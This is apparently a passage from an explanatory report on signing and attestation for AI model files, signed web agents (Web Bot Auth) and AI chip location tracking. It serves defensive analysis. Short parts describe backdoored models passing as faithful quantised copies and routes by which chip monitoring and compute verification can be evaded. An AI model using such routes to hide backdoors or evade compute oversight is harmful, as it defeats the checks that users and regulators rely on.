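Few of the failures elsewhere suggest tampering. On Maven and PyPI, problems with public keys caused more than 99% of the failures in 2023, mostly because the keys had expired, their owners had revoked them, or the researchers could not find them. A signature can't be checked without its key, so a missing key doesn't show that the signature is invalid. Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys and declined to share them, so Schorlemmer and colleagues relied on whether the site marked a commit as verified. We therefore can't tell from the 20.2% how many of the other signatures were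 invalid.

Even on Maven, which requires signatures, only about 71% of files in 2023 had a valid one (97.1% were signed, and 72.9% of those signatures were valid). The requirement does not ensure that people look after their keys. A user who accepted only files with valid signatures would have refused the other 29%, nearly all of them presumably published in good faith.

Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no effect on signing from publicised attacks, including SolarWinds, or from new government guidance and industry standards. Docker Hub was itself breached in April 2019, and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, but signing there did not visibly increase. It rose at the start of 2020, a few months after the registry began showing more information about where images came from. The researchers left Hugging Face out of the statistical tests because it had too few signatures, so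 the finding concerns software developers and might not hold for model publishers.

Outside Maven, an artifact was about forty times as likely to have a signature if an earlier artifact in the same package had one. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that the initial effort of signing is a significant barrier. Some of the difference must come from the maintainers themselves, though, since someone who cares enough to sign once would probably sign again however hard the first time was.

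### What has changed since 2023

Two hubs now sign models for their publishers. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all NVIDIA-published models in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. Signed models have a badge on their web page. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, a Google-owned site for sharing models and datasets. The prototype signs each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, and Kaggle then checks the signature and displays the result. By July 2026, Maruseac was describing both signing and checking as part of how Kaggle works.

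Automatic signing removes most of the effort that Schorlemmer and colleagues identified as a barrier. It does so for people who upload malware too, so a signature on Kaggle hardly changes the odds that a model is harmful. The signature is still useful for attribution, because an impostor's model carries the impostor's own account name, which users can compare with the name they expected.

There appears to be no published 2026 count of signed models or of users who check signatures. The old percentages are a poor guide because Hugging Face grew from about 590,000 models in April 2024 to more than 3 million by September 2026 (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Checking probably lags behind signing. Maruseac described automatic checks in PyTorch and JAX, the software frameworks that load models, as a future possibility. He also listed Ollama, which downloads a model in the background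 the first time a user runs it, among the tools that still need to add signing support.

### Declared scope

If a publisher signs every model it releases, a missing signature is evidence that a model isn't the publisher's, even if no one else signs theirs. CoSAI, discussing intellectual property protection, argues that one company cannot pass off a model as another's if the other company already signs all its models. This slightly overstates the protection, because an impostor can still fool users who don't know about the other company's practice or don't check for a signature.

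In its statement about NGC, NVIDIA declares which models its signing covers. Suppose 10,000 files are circulating under the names of NVIDIA models added to the catalogue after March 2025, and 100 of them are forgeries. None of the forgeries has a valid NVIDIA signature, because creating a valid signature requires NVIDIA's private key.

If NVIDIA signed only a tenth of its releases, 8,910 of the 9,900 genuine files would have no signature. An unsigned file would then have a 1.1% chance of being forged, hardly more than the 1% chance for any file. If NVIDIA signed 99.9% of its releases, only about ten genuine files would have no signature, and an unsigned file would have a 91% chance of being forged. Unsigned models from other publishers do not affect these chances, because the user is comparing this file only with others that bear NVIDIA's name.

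A missing signature is strong evidence of forgery only if the signing rate is very high. Even at 99%, the chance that an unsigned release is forged is only 50%. Signing works better here than it does for AI agents, because a forger cannot sign as NVIDIA without stealing its key, whereas the operator of a harmful agent can choose to sign.

A missing signature is weaker evidence of forgery when honest copying can separate genuine files from their signatures. If this has happened to one genuine file in ten, an unsigned file has only a 9% chance of being forged. The user can often check whether such a file is genuine, because NGC offers each signature as a separate download. The user can fetch the signature for that version and test the files against it. If they match, the copy is genuine. If they don't, or if NGC has no signature for a version within the scope, the user has good reason to reject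 the copy.

A user also needs to know which models are supposed to be signed. NVIDIA's statement applies to models that it publishes itself, while Maruseac said that any model on NVIDIA's hub released since April is signed. A user relying on Maruseac's version could therefore mistake another company's unsigned model in the catalogue for a forgery, even though NVIDIA's statement doesn't cover it. Neither version covers models outside the catalogue. NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, but owning that hub would not commit the people who upload models there to signing them.

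NVIDIA's signature identifies the model's publisher, which is not necessarily the company that trained it. For example, one of NVIDIA's illustrations of a signed model is a catalogue page for Llama 3.1, which Meta developed.

### Removing a credential: lessons from email and the web

An attacker who can't forge a credential can remove it, which is called stripping. If a program checks signatures when it finds them but also loads unsigned models, an attacker can get past the check by deleting the signature file. Maruseac described a future in which a framework stops loading a model if its signature fails. Unless the framework also knew which publishers sign their models, it would block a fake NVIDIA model with an invalid signature but load the same model with no signature.

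Email had this problem for years. A mail server can sign outgoing messages on behalf of its domain (the part of an address after the @), but many honest domains did not sign, so a receiver could conclude very little from a missing signature. A forger could write any domain in the From line and leave the message unsigned. DMARC, a standard specified in 2015, lets a domain's owner publish a policy in the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names. The receiver looks up the policy for the domain in the From line. The message passes if it has a valid signature from that domain or came from a network address that the domain's owner has approved. If a message fails both tests, the owner can ask receivers to do nothing, treat it as suspicious, or reject it.

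Removing the signature from a message no longer helps a forger, because the forger cannot delete the domain owner's policy from the directory. This protection doesn't depend on other domains joining, but it does require receivers to look up the policy and the owner to ask for more than "do nothing".

A strict DMARC policy can also block legitimate email. Mailing lists often add a footer to members' messages, which breaks the signature, and then send them from the list's network address. When Yahoo switched to "reject" in April 2014, other providers refused legitimate messages that Yahoo users had sent through such lists. If a model publisher set a strict policy, users would similarly reject genuine copies from mirrors that drop the signature file, although they could fetch the missing signature again.

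Attackers could also strip the encryption from visits to websites. When an address begins with "https", the connection is encrypted and the browser checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached the right site. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike demonstrated a tool that exploited visits beginning with an unencrypted request. An attacker on the same network, for example in a café, could intercept the request, open an encrypted connection to the real site, and pass the pages back to the victim unencrypted. The browser gave no warning because it had requested an unencrypted page.

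HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security), a 2012 standard, lets a site instruct browsers to use only encrypted connections to it for a set period, often a year. The browser stores this instruction and refuses an unencrypted connection even if an attacker offers one. On a first visit, however, the browser has no stored instruction, and an attacker who is already intercepting the connection can remove both the instruction and the encryption. Browser makers therefore ship a built-in list of sites that always require encryption.

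In both systems, the record of what to expect is kept where the attacker cannot edit it, in a directory, the browser's own memory, or a list shipped with the software. NVIDIA describes the scope of its signing in a blog post, which a loading program will not check. Someone downloading an NVIDIA model for the first time, from a mirror that has dropped the signature, has the same problem as a browser on its first visit to a site. Hubs or frameworks could ship a list of publishers that sign everything, including the dates and catalogues each promise covers and the identity each publisher signs with.

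### Names that fall outside every scope

A declared scope protects a name only when the checker looks up that name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) documents an impersonation under a different publisher name. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter. In May 2026 HiddenLayer found a repository named Open-OSS/privacy-filter, with a description copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to run a file, which on Windows fetched malware that collected passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

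The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

Even if OpenAI had promised to sign every model it released, a program that looked up the repository's owner would have found no promise from "Open-OSS" and treated the model like any other unsigned one. The impostor could also have signed the files as Open-OSS, and the signature would have passed. Only a user who believed the model came from OpenAI and checked it against OpenAI's identity would have caught the fraud. DMARC has the same gap, since a fraudster can register a domain one letter different from a bank's and publish a correct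 policy for it.

HiddenLayer also found nearly identical malicious code in six repositories under another account, five of which had "GGUF" in their names. GGUF is a file format for compressed models. People other than the model's developer often publish these files, so a user would not expect the developer's signature on one.

### Copies that lose the original signature

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16. Quantising changes the weight files, so their hashes no longer match the developer's manifest. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) also changes the weights, and converting a model to another file format changes the files even if the weights stay the same. CoSAI proposes that whoever makes the new version sign it. The signature identifies who made the copy but does not show that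 the copy is faithful to the original. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantiser can validly sign a copy containing a backdoor.

A user could instead repeat the quantisation and see whether the result is identical. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained suitable files. No publisher had recorded everything needed to rebuild a file byte for byte. By comparison, independent testers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a version of the Linux operating system.

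The zero is partly due to the format, which has no field for the software environment that produced the file. For up to 148 of the 198, the original weights and any calibration data were publicly available. The environment matters because some builds of the quantising program compute a multiplication and an addition in one step and round once, while others round after each. When two possible scales for a block of weights are almost equally good, the difference in rounding can change which one the program picks, and so which bytes it writes.

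Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories by one publisher, but the model cards gave enough information to rebuild only one. Adding the rounding setting and the publisher's choice of precision for each part of the model let them rebuild seven of the eight on ordinary x86 processors. Turning off the one-step calculation made the results identical on the two types of computer they compared, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they tested. So publishers could make many quantised copies checkable with little extra work, mainly by recording a few more settings.

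If a user repeated the quantisation and got an exact match, that would link the copy to the original, and the developer's signature would identify who made the original. The match would not show whether someone had designed the original to misbehave only after quantisation. Fine-tuned models are harder to check, because the user would have to repeat the training. Developers can avoid some of these problems by publishing and signing quantised versions themselves, which brings those copies within their declared scope.

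Maruseac's group also wants the next version of OMS to keep signed statements about a model's history in a single file. One statement might record that model B is a quantised copy of model A. An early proposal put each signed statement on its own line, and Maruseac acknowledges that someone could delete a line. For instance, a distributor could remove a statement recording a poor test result, and the signatures on the remaining lines would still be valid. The user would notice only if they had another way of knowing which statements the file should contain.

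## Signed AI agents on a web of mostly unsigned traffic

An operator that signs its AI agent's requests can protect the agent from impersonation even if nobody else on the web signs, just as NVIDIA can protect its name on model files. The protection is strongest if the operator signs every request, but Google and Meta sign only part of their agents' traffic. Signatures also do little to identify agents that work inside a person's own browser, because a website can hardly tell their requests from the person's.

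### How a site checks a signed request

Suppose an agent asks the online shop for a product page and signs the request with Web Bot Auth. The agent adds three headers to the request. Signature-Agent gives the web address where the operator publishes its keys. Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, its creation and expiry times, and a fingerprint of the key. Signature contains the signature itself. In their August 2026 draft, Meunier and Major only recommended sending Signature-Agent, but they have required it since September.

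The shop fetches the key list from a fixed location on the operator's domain. It finds the key that matches the fingerprint, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the list for later requests. From then on the shop recognises the operator by its address, not its key, so the operator can change keys without losing its reputation. To do this, the operator publishes the new key next to the old one for a while, then removes the old one.

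The shop must also remember which address each key came from. If it looked up keys by fingerprint alone, an attacker could publish a key at its own address, send a request so that the shop stores the key, and then send a second request that names ChatGPT's address but is signed with the attacker's key. The shop would accept the second request as ChatGPT's. OpenAI could not notice or stop this, because the shop would never check OpenAI's list.

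The signature must cover the Signature-Agent entry and either the site's name or the full page address. Meunier and Major warn that a signature covering only that entry and the site's name is valid for any request to the same site until it expires. Someone who copied the headers from an agent's visit to a product page could reuse them to place an order. Encryption hides the headers from strangers on the network, but not from a proxy that handles the shop's traffic. An agent can reduce the risk by also signing the path and the method, which indicates whether the request reads a page or submits data. To protect the contents of a submitted form, it must also add and sign a hash of them. Meunier and Major leave these extra protections optional, and they note that most automated requests only read pages.

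The drafts recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check whether it has seen the same signature before. A site could make that check with a nonce, a random number that the agent uses only once. The August draft advised agents to include one, but the September draft does not require one, so short lifetimes are the main defence against copied signatures.

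If a thief steals a key, the operator can only remove it from the list. Sites go on accepting the key until their stored copies of the list expire, and the operator cannot tell them to refresh sooner. In Meunier and Major's example, sites may keep a list for a day. A shop that fetched the list an hour before the operator removed the key would accept the thief's requests for another 23 hours. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that acts faster, but these help only against someone who has copied a signature, because a thief who has the key can keep signing new requests.

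### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature does not establish who operates an agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised its request, so each site has to judge those things itself. Identifying the operator is hard when many customers share one service. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, on which other companies run their agents, signs browser traffic with a single service key, though Rijo reports that Amazon plans separate keys for customers. If one customer's agent misbehaves, a shop that blocks the service's address also blocks every other customer. Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes the general difficulty that intermediaries hide users from servers. A Hashed User ID partly solves this by letting a site act against one account behind a shared agent, as Rijo explains in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare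 argues* (2026). A new coalition is also taking the question of agent identity to the IETF, although nobody has named its members.

Even a well-known, honest agent may do something its user never asked for. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent uses a remote browser, and both sign the request. The browser's signature covers the agent's, so the site can see that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. The site still cannot conclude that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, let alone that Alice wanted the result. Shops need other safeguards for that, such as spending caps or asking the customer to confirm. The problem is becoming more urgent. Rijo (2026), in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*, reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months.

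The charter of the IETF group working on the protocol, available on its *Web Bot Auth* page, excludes authenticating an agent's user, assigning reputations to bots, and telling non-participating bots apart from people.

### Where the standard stands

Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025 and was using message signatures to verify bots by July. Standardisation has taken much longer. The IETF approved a charter for a working group in October 2025, with a plan to send finished specifications for final review by April 2026. The group did not adopt its first draft of the protocol until 1 September 2026.

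Meunier and Major's adopted draft expires on 5 March 2027, and a newer version may replace it before then. Web Bot Auth is therefore still a work in progress at the end of 2026, though several large companies already use it. Early adopters have had to deal with changes to the draft, such as a new format for the Signature-Agent header, and some operators still send the old format.

### Who signs, and how much

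Google signs only some of its agent's requests, so a missing signature is no reason to doubt that a request came from Google. Google advises sites to keep network addresses and reverse DNS (looking up which domain an address belongs to) as their default checks and to treat signatures as a supplement.

Meta has not announced that it signs any requests. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Jérôme Segura, who leads threat research at the bot-detection company DataDome, noticed signatures on some requests from Meta-WebIndexer, a search crawler, and from Muse, an assistant that browses and shops for people from Meta's cloud servers. Segura says that the signing began around 12 October and has increased since, but still covers "a relatively small number" of requests, and gives no count or percentage. Calling it a test is Segura's interpretation of the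 traffic, since Meta's crawler documentation at the end of October mentioned only address checks.

OpenAI signs requests from its ChatGPT agent, but sites cannot infer from this whether ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages to answer users' questions, also signs its requests. DataDome counts ChatGPT-User separately. Sites need to know which requests each product signs, because one company may run several agents with different practices.

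These reports don't show what share of agent traffic is signed. DataDome's reports for the first two quarters of 2026 count agent requests in the billions but don't give the number signed. The nearest figure is DataDome's estimate that 80% of AI agents do not properly identify themselves. The other 20% do not necessarily sign their requests, since an agent can also identify itself with a name and a published network address.

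A few companies could quickly change the share of agent requests that are signed. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* (2026) counted 17.7 billion agent requests in three months, including crawlers, and 3.75 billion of them came from Meta-WebIndexer. If Meta had signed all of those, one additional operator would have put signatures on 21% of the agent requests on DataDome's network. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reports that Muse sent most of the agent requests that HUMAN, another security firm, saw in one month. Most agent requests in that data went to product and search pages rather than checkout.

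So the overall figure for signed requests could soon look high while small operators still sign almost none of theirs. That figure would be of very little use to a shop judging an unsigned request from an unfamiliar operator.

### Protecting a name from impostors

Some sites admit well-known agents by name, which gives the operators of other bots a reason to use those names. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted 16.4 million requests falsely labeled as coming from Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's crawler for AI training data, and 7.9 million falsely labeled as coming from ChatGPT-User. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation; nearly 2.4% of the requests using its name were fraudulent.

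DataDome sells bot detection, so it has an interest in making impersonation look serious. Its figures come from the traffic of more than 400 businesses, which may not be typical of the web. The large counts are also small relative to total traffic. DataDome's second report lists 3.1 billion Meta-ExternalAgent requests for the first quarter. The 16.4 million impostor requests would be about 0.5% of that total if they were spread over the whole quarter. But DataDome's chart of impersonation covers only February, and they would be about 1.6% of an average month's requests. The true rates could be higher, because DataDome counted only the impostors it caught.

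Signing lets a site catch impostors without knowing anything about the rest of its traffic. If 24 of 1,000 requests in PerplexityBot's name were fraudulent and Perplexity signed all of its own, those 24 would be the only ones without a valid signature, apart from any genuine requests that lost theirs in transit. If Perplexity signed only half, 488 genuine requests would also be unsigned, and an unsigned request would have only a 4.7% chance of being fraudulent. If it signed 99%, the chance would be 71%. The same effect occurs with NVIDIA's models, and it is why partial signing, like Google's and Meta's, lets a site confirm some genuine requests but does little to help it recognise false ones.

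Sites can catch many impostors by checking the sender's IP address against a list that the operator publishes. A signature adds fairly little to this check when the operator is a large company with stable addresses of its own, but it adds more when the agent runs on rented servers, whose addresses may soon pass to another customer. DataDome advises sites to use both methods.

Many sites use neither. DataDome sent requests under false agent names to roughly 700,000 of the world's most visited websites, and the majority returned "200 OK", the normal status for a successful request. A server can return the same status with a reduced page or a puzzle for the visitor to solve, so this does not prove that every site served its full page. But the result fits a separate DataDome test, reported by Rijo, in which 65.3% of 21,491 sites let through all ten of its automated visitors.

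A bot that impersonates a well-known operator gains nothing at a site that admits everyone, but it can harm the operator, because a site that notices bad behaviour may block the operator's name. Nottingham lists this as one of the reasons bots might want authentication. At a site that checks signatures, the impostor can drop the name and claim to be an ordinary Chrome browser. Signing therefore protects the operator's reputation more reliably than it protects the site.

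### Agents inside a person's browser

Muse can sign because it runs on Meta's servers, where Meta can keep the private key secret. Other agents run in the browser on the user's computer, or in an app where the user has already logged in. They use the user's network address, cookies and account, so their purchases can look to the shop just like the user's own.

A browser could add signature headers, as an existing Chrome extension does. The difficulty is where to keep the private key. If every copy of the browser contained the same key, anyone could extract it from their own copy and sign whatever they liked. If each copy had a different key, the signature would identify one person's browser across all the sites it visited. Meunier and Major warn against this because a key tied to an individual exposes personal information and enables tracking. The browser could instead send each request to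 the company's servers for signing, but then the company would learn which sites its users visit.

Even a working signature would not establish what happened in a session that mixes human and agent actions. A person might choose a jacket, ask the agent to find a cheaper one, then finish the purchase by hand. Whether the shop should call that session automated depends as much on how it defines the term as on what it can detect. Nottingham remarks that "bot vs. human" is probably an unhelpful division.

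Browsers of this kind already generate meaningful traffic. DataDome found that about 20% of its agentic browser requests in February 2026 went to online retailers, 17% to property sites and 15% to travel sites. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reports a further surge in the third quarter. These figures cover only the sessions DataDome recognised, and the sessions it missed were probably the ones that looked most human.

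### Fingerprinting as a fallback

When an agent doesn't identify itself, a site can look for traces of automation. This is called fingerprinting, and the FP-Agent study applied it to browsing agents. A script on the page can collect technical details of the browser and record how the visitor scrolls, clicks and types. Researchers record visits by known agents and by people, train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on visits it has not seen. Good test results apply to the agents tested, and an update to one of those agents can remove the traces the classifier relied on.

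A classifier misses some agents and wrongly flags some people. Because most sites have many more human visitors than undeclared agents, even a low rate of false alarms can be a problem. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. If a shop gets 10,000 visits and 100 are by undeclared agents, the classifier flags 95 agents and 99 people, so more than half of the visitors it flags are human.

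Where agents are common, a much smaller share of flagged visits are by people. One DataDome customer found that agents made up 9.75% of its traffic over 30 days. At that share, only about 9% of the visits flagged by the same classifier would be by people. But the 9.75% includes crawlers that openly give their names, which a site doesn't need fingerprinting to identify, so the relevant share, that of undeclared agents, must be lower.

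Fingerprinting can only suggest that a visitor is software, not that the software is doing harm. A shop that refused every flagged visitor would turn away some human visitors, as well as agents acting for paying customers. It would be safer to use the flag to decide which visitors to ask for more evidence. Segura still considers fingerprinting necessary for Meta's traffic, because so few of Meta's requests are signed.

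### The dispute over who is left outside

At the IETF meeting in Montréal in November 2025, several participants argued that Web Bot Auth might make the web worse. Daniel Gillmor, who had raised the case of the price-checking bot, expected sites and evasive bots to keep fighting whatever the group did, in which case the total effect of Web Bot Auth would be "a fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper questioned whether sites needed to know a bot's identity at all, since they care about its behaviour and identity seemed a poor proxy for that. The opposition was strong enough that the chairs skipped the detailed proposals. One of the chairs, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

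*The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026), published by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) in June 2026, supports protecting sites from bots that overload them but calls cryptographic identification a much more dangerous path. If sites could identify every bot, they could admit only those on an approved list and charge for a place on it. The EFF argues that this would shut out researchers, archivists and startups that cannot pay, and let sites block competitors and dissidents.

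The prediction about payment is plausible. In July 2025, Cloudflare began accepting message signatures from verified bots and, on the same day, launched a trial of a system that charges crawlers for access. Rijo points out that a site must be able to identify a crawler to charge it. The prediction about exclusion is less certain. A site must recognise unsigned bots before it can refuse them, and Nottingham notes that a bot that looks like a typical browser can probably carry on as before. The independent bots most at risk are therefore those that identify themselves as bots but have no reputation.

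Supporters of signing reply that small operators are worse off under the current system, in which sites judge most bots by their network addresses. Nottingham says a bot on rented servers loses its reputation whenever it has to change address, and can be judged by the behaviour of others using the same one. Meunier and Major add that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, and that the block may already have a bad reputation from a previous user. By comparison, publishing a key costs almost nothing. At the Montréal meeting, Thibault Meunier conceded that the proposal had jumped to a solution, but said it was also meant to get bots fair access to the internet.

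This is a good answer for a small operator that sites already know and would like to keep admitting. It doesn't help a newcomer much. A new key gives the newcomer a name that sites can verify, but they have no reason yet to trust that name. Mark Nottingham acknowledged the problem in Montréal, warning that bots' reputations would build up over time and might lead to centralisation. (Nottingham's written draft takes no side on which uses the group should support.)

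Intermediaries can also reintroduce barriers that the protocol avoids. Meunier and Major designed it so that a bot and a site need no prior relationship, but Cloudflare requires operators to register their key lists before it counts their traffic as verified. A new operator that follows the draft fully may still need Cloudflare's approval to benefit from signing at the many sites Cloudflare protects.

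Site owners have grievances too. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's two main crawlers made 9.1 billion requests on DataDome's network and sent almost no visitors in return. Nottingham observes that some people see bots as a check on powerful sites, but that some bots have disproportionate power themselves. A rule that kept all bots anonymous would protect Meta's crawlers as well as the Internet Archive's.

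### Separating permission from identity

Eric Rescorla told the Montréal meeting that the group should protect sites from bots that generate heavy traffic rather than help sites discriminate between particular bots. *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, his IETF draft with Barnes, takes this approach. An anchor vouches for a bot without revealing which one it is, and the bot can then prove that it has permission to make a limited number of requests.

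The bot first registers with an anchor, which might require it to belong to a registered company, control a domain name or pay $100. If the bot qualifies, the anchor gives it a signed endorsement. When the bot first visits the shop, it uses a zero-knowledge proof, which proves that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The shop learns that the visitor has a valid endorsement from that anchor, but not which endorsement.

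To stop the bot from using one endorsement repeatedly, the proof includes a number calculated from the endorsement, the shop's domain and the current time period. If the bot tries again at the same shop in the same period, the number is the same and the shop can refuse. The number is different at another site, so the two sites cannot use it to link the visits. If the shop accepts the proof, it issues the bot an anonymous credential limited to, for example, 1,000 requests a day. The bot presents this credential on later requests, which takes much less computation than repeating the proof.

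A site can use the scheme to limit traffic or to admit only bots that meet some standard. It can't keep a list of blocked bots or audit what a particular bot has done, because both require identifying the bot. Rescorla and Barnes accept this limitation to make discrimination harder. They also concede that some abuse becomes harder to detect, such as a bot trying stolen passwords on many accounts.

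The limits are only as strong as the anchor's registration rules. If an anchor charges $100 and does no other checks, someone could register 50 times for $5,000 and make 50,000 requests a day at a shop that intended to allow each operator 1,000. Stricter checks would prevent this but would exclude some of the small operators the scheme is meant to help.

Rescorla and Barnes would like bots to need only a few credentials, which is easiest if there are few anchors or if sites settle on a few common policies. They suggest that a large company that delivers pages for many websites could run an anchor. If that company refused to endorse a bot, the bot would lose access to every site that accepted no other anchor. Anonymity would not help a bot that no anchor will endorse, because it only keeps sites from singling out bots that have an endorsement.

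The scheme is at a much earlier stage than Web Bot Auth. Rescorla and Barnes warn that it has not yet had significant security analysis. They also note that the protocol they build on seems to leave out the site's identity when it calculates the one-time number. If so, this flaw might prevent a bot that had used its endorsement at one site from using it at the next.

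## Attested computing hardware beside chips nobody monitors

Anyone with good production figures can estimate how many AI chips go unmonitored, whereas nobody can count the unsigned agents on the web. Only a few companies make the chips, each one costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a chip can't be copied like a model file. High coverage can still be misleading, because even if 95% of chips supported attestation, the other 5% might be enough to train a frontier model many times over.

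### What a chip can prove

An AI chip can attest to its identity, the state of its firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) and its approximate location, but it is much harder to prove what the chip has been computing.

NVIDIA has built identity and firmware checks into its data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, since the H100 generation of 2022. During manufacture, each GPU gets its own private key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for the matching public key. When the GPU starts, it hashes its firmware. A remote checker sends it a single-use random number, and the GPU returns a signed report containing this number and the hashes, so nobody can reuse an old report. The checker confirms that NVIDIA issued the certificate and has not revoked it, then compares the hashes with the values NVIDIA publishes for genuine firmware.

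Passing an attestation check shows that a GPU is genuine and was running known firmware when it was checked. It does not show who owns the GPU, where it is or what program it is running.

The time a chip takes to reply to a server can be evidence of its location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that would answer servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply 10 milliseconds after asking, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. That rules out China, whose nearest territory is much further away, but it does not distinguish Singapore from neighbouring Malaysia. A slow reply does not show that the chip is far away, since the network might be busy. The method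 also depends on the private key staying inside the chip, which Scher and Thiergart regard as its main security issue.

Some chips can already provide evidence about a single job. NVIDIA's GPUs support "confidential computing", which protects a customer's data and code from the company that runs the data centre. Scher and Thiergart suggest that two countries could use it to evaluate a model on hardware that runs only code both have approved. But they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state. A state hiding a violation would have the hardware in its possession, and would have more to gain from attacking it than a cloud company, which would be risking its business.

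Showing that a whole data centre did only what its owner declared is still a research problem. The methods Baker and colleagues consider include logs kept by the chips themselves, network taps that would copy the data passing between chips so that a checker could compare it with the declared work, and sensors that would measure the data centre's power use. Owners could add some of these devices to chips that have no attestation function. Baker and colleagues expect both the built-in and the external methods to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress.

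| Claim | Evidence | State at the end of 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signature with a key the manufacturer vouches for | In products | Who owns or uses the chip |
| Firmware state | Hashes compared with the manufacturer's list | In products | What program the chip runs |
| Approximate location | Time taken to reply to known servers | In limited use | Who uses the chip remotely |
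| One job | Protected execution of approved code | Partly in products | What else the chip did |
| All work in a data centre | Chip logs, network taps, power sensors, repeated calculations | Proposals | Whether other data centres exist |

All of this evidence requires some trust in the manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for chip-based verification. A Chinese verifier, for instance, might not believe an American company's claim that a key belongs to a genuine chip with no hidden functions.

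### Location checks in practice

Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that NVIDIA's location software, Fleet Intelligence, is free and that NVIDIA promotes it for monitoring GPUs worldwide, checking their health and verifying their integrity with cryptography. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Fleet Intelligence estimates location from communication delays and other data that the servers report.

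On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. It said Fleet Intelligence then covered just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. If the world has 10 million comparable chips, that is about 1%, so a missing location report from an arbitrary chip would mean almost nothing.

The requirement could make a missing report from a neocloud much more informative. NVIDIA knows roughly how many GPUs it sold each one and can compare that number with the reports, much as a declared scope tells users which model files should be signed. If a company bought 8,000 GPUs and 7,400 of them report from its data centres, someone can ask about the other 600. But the chips a government would most like to find are in smuggled servers, whose buyers have made no such agreement with NVIDIA.

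Congress may go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques feasible at the time.

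The bill might not require chips to attest to anything. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements from companies, and a signal that a GPU sends when it comes online. Rehman says the Commerce Department would choose among them and that one would be enough. Compliance of 100% could therefore mean that every chip had sent a signal, or only that every exporter had submitted a statement.

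Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" on-site audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a weakness because an audit the owner expects mainly shows what was in the building that day. But the wording doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from ordering surprise visits.

Opinions on feasibility tend to follow commercial interest. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Among the bill's supporters, three companies that wrote to Congress develop location technology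 themselves, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026), relaying an NBC report.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It is one of three chip-security bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a slate of chip measures on 3 December. As worded, the bill would cover only chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would not reach chips that stay in the United States, chips already abroad that don't change hands, or chips that Chinese companies make for themselves.

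### Counting the remainder

An operator can start a thousand new agents in minutes, so there is no stable total from which to subtract the signed ones. Chips are different. Most advanced AI chips come from the factories of one Taiwanese company, TSMC, and three companies make nearly all of the specialised memory they need. Scher and Thiergart describe the supply chain as narrow and amenable to monitoring. An analyst with access to its records could draw up a simple account:

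unaccounted compute = chips produced − chips attested − chips known to be retired

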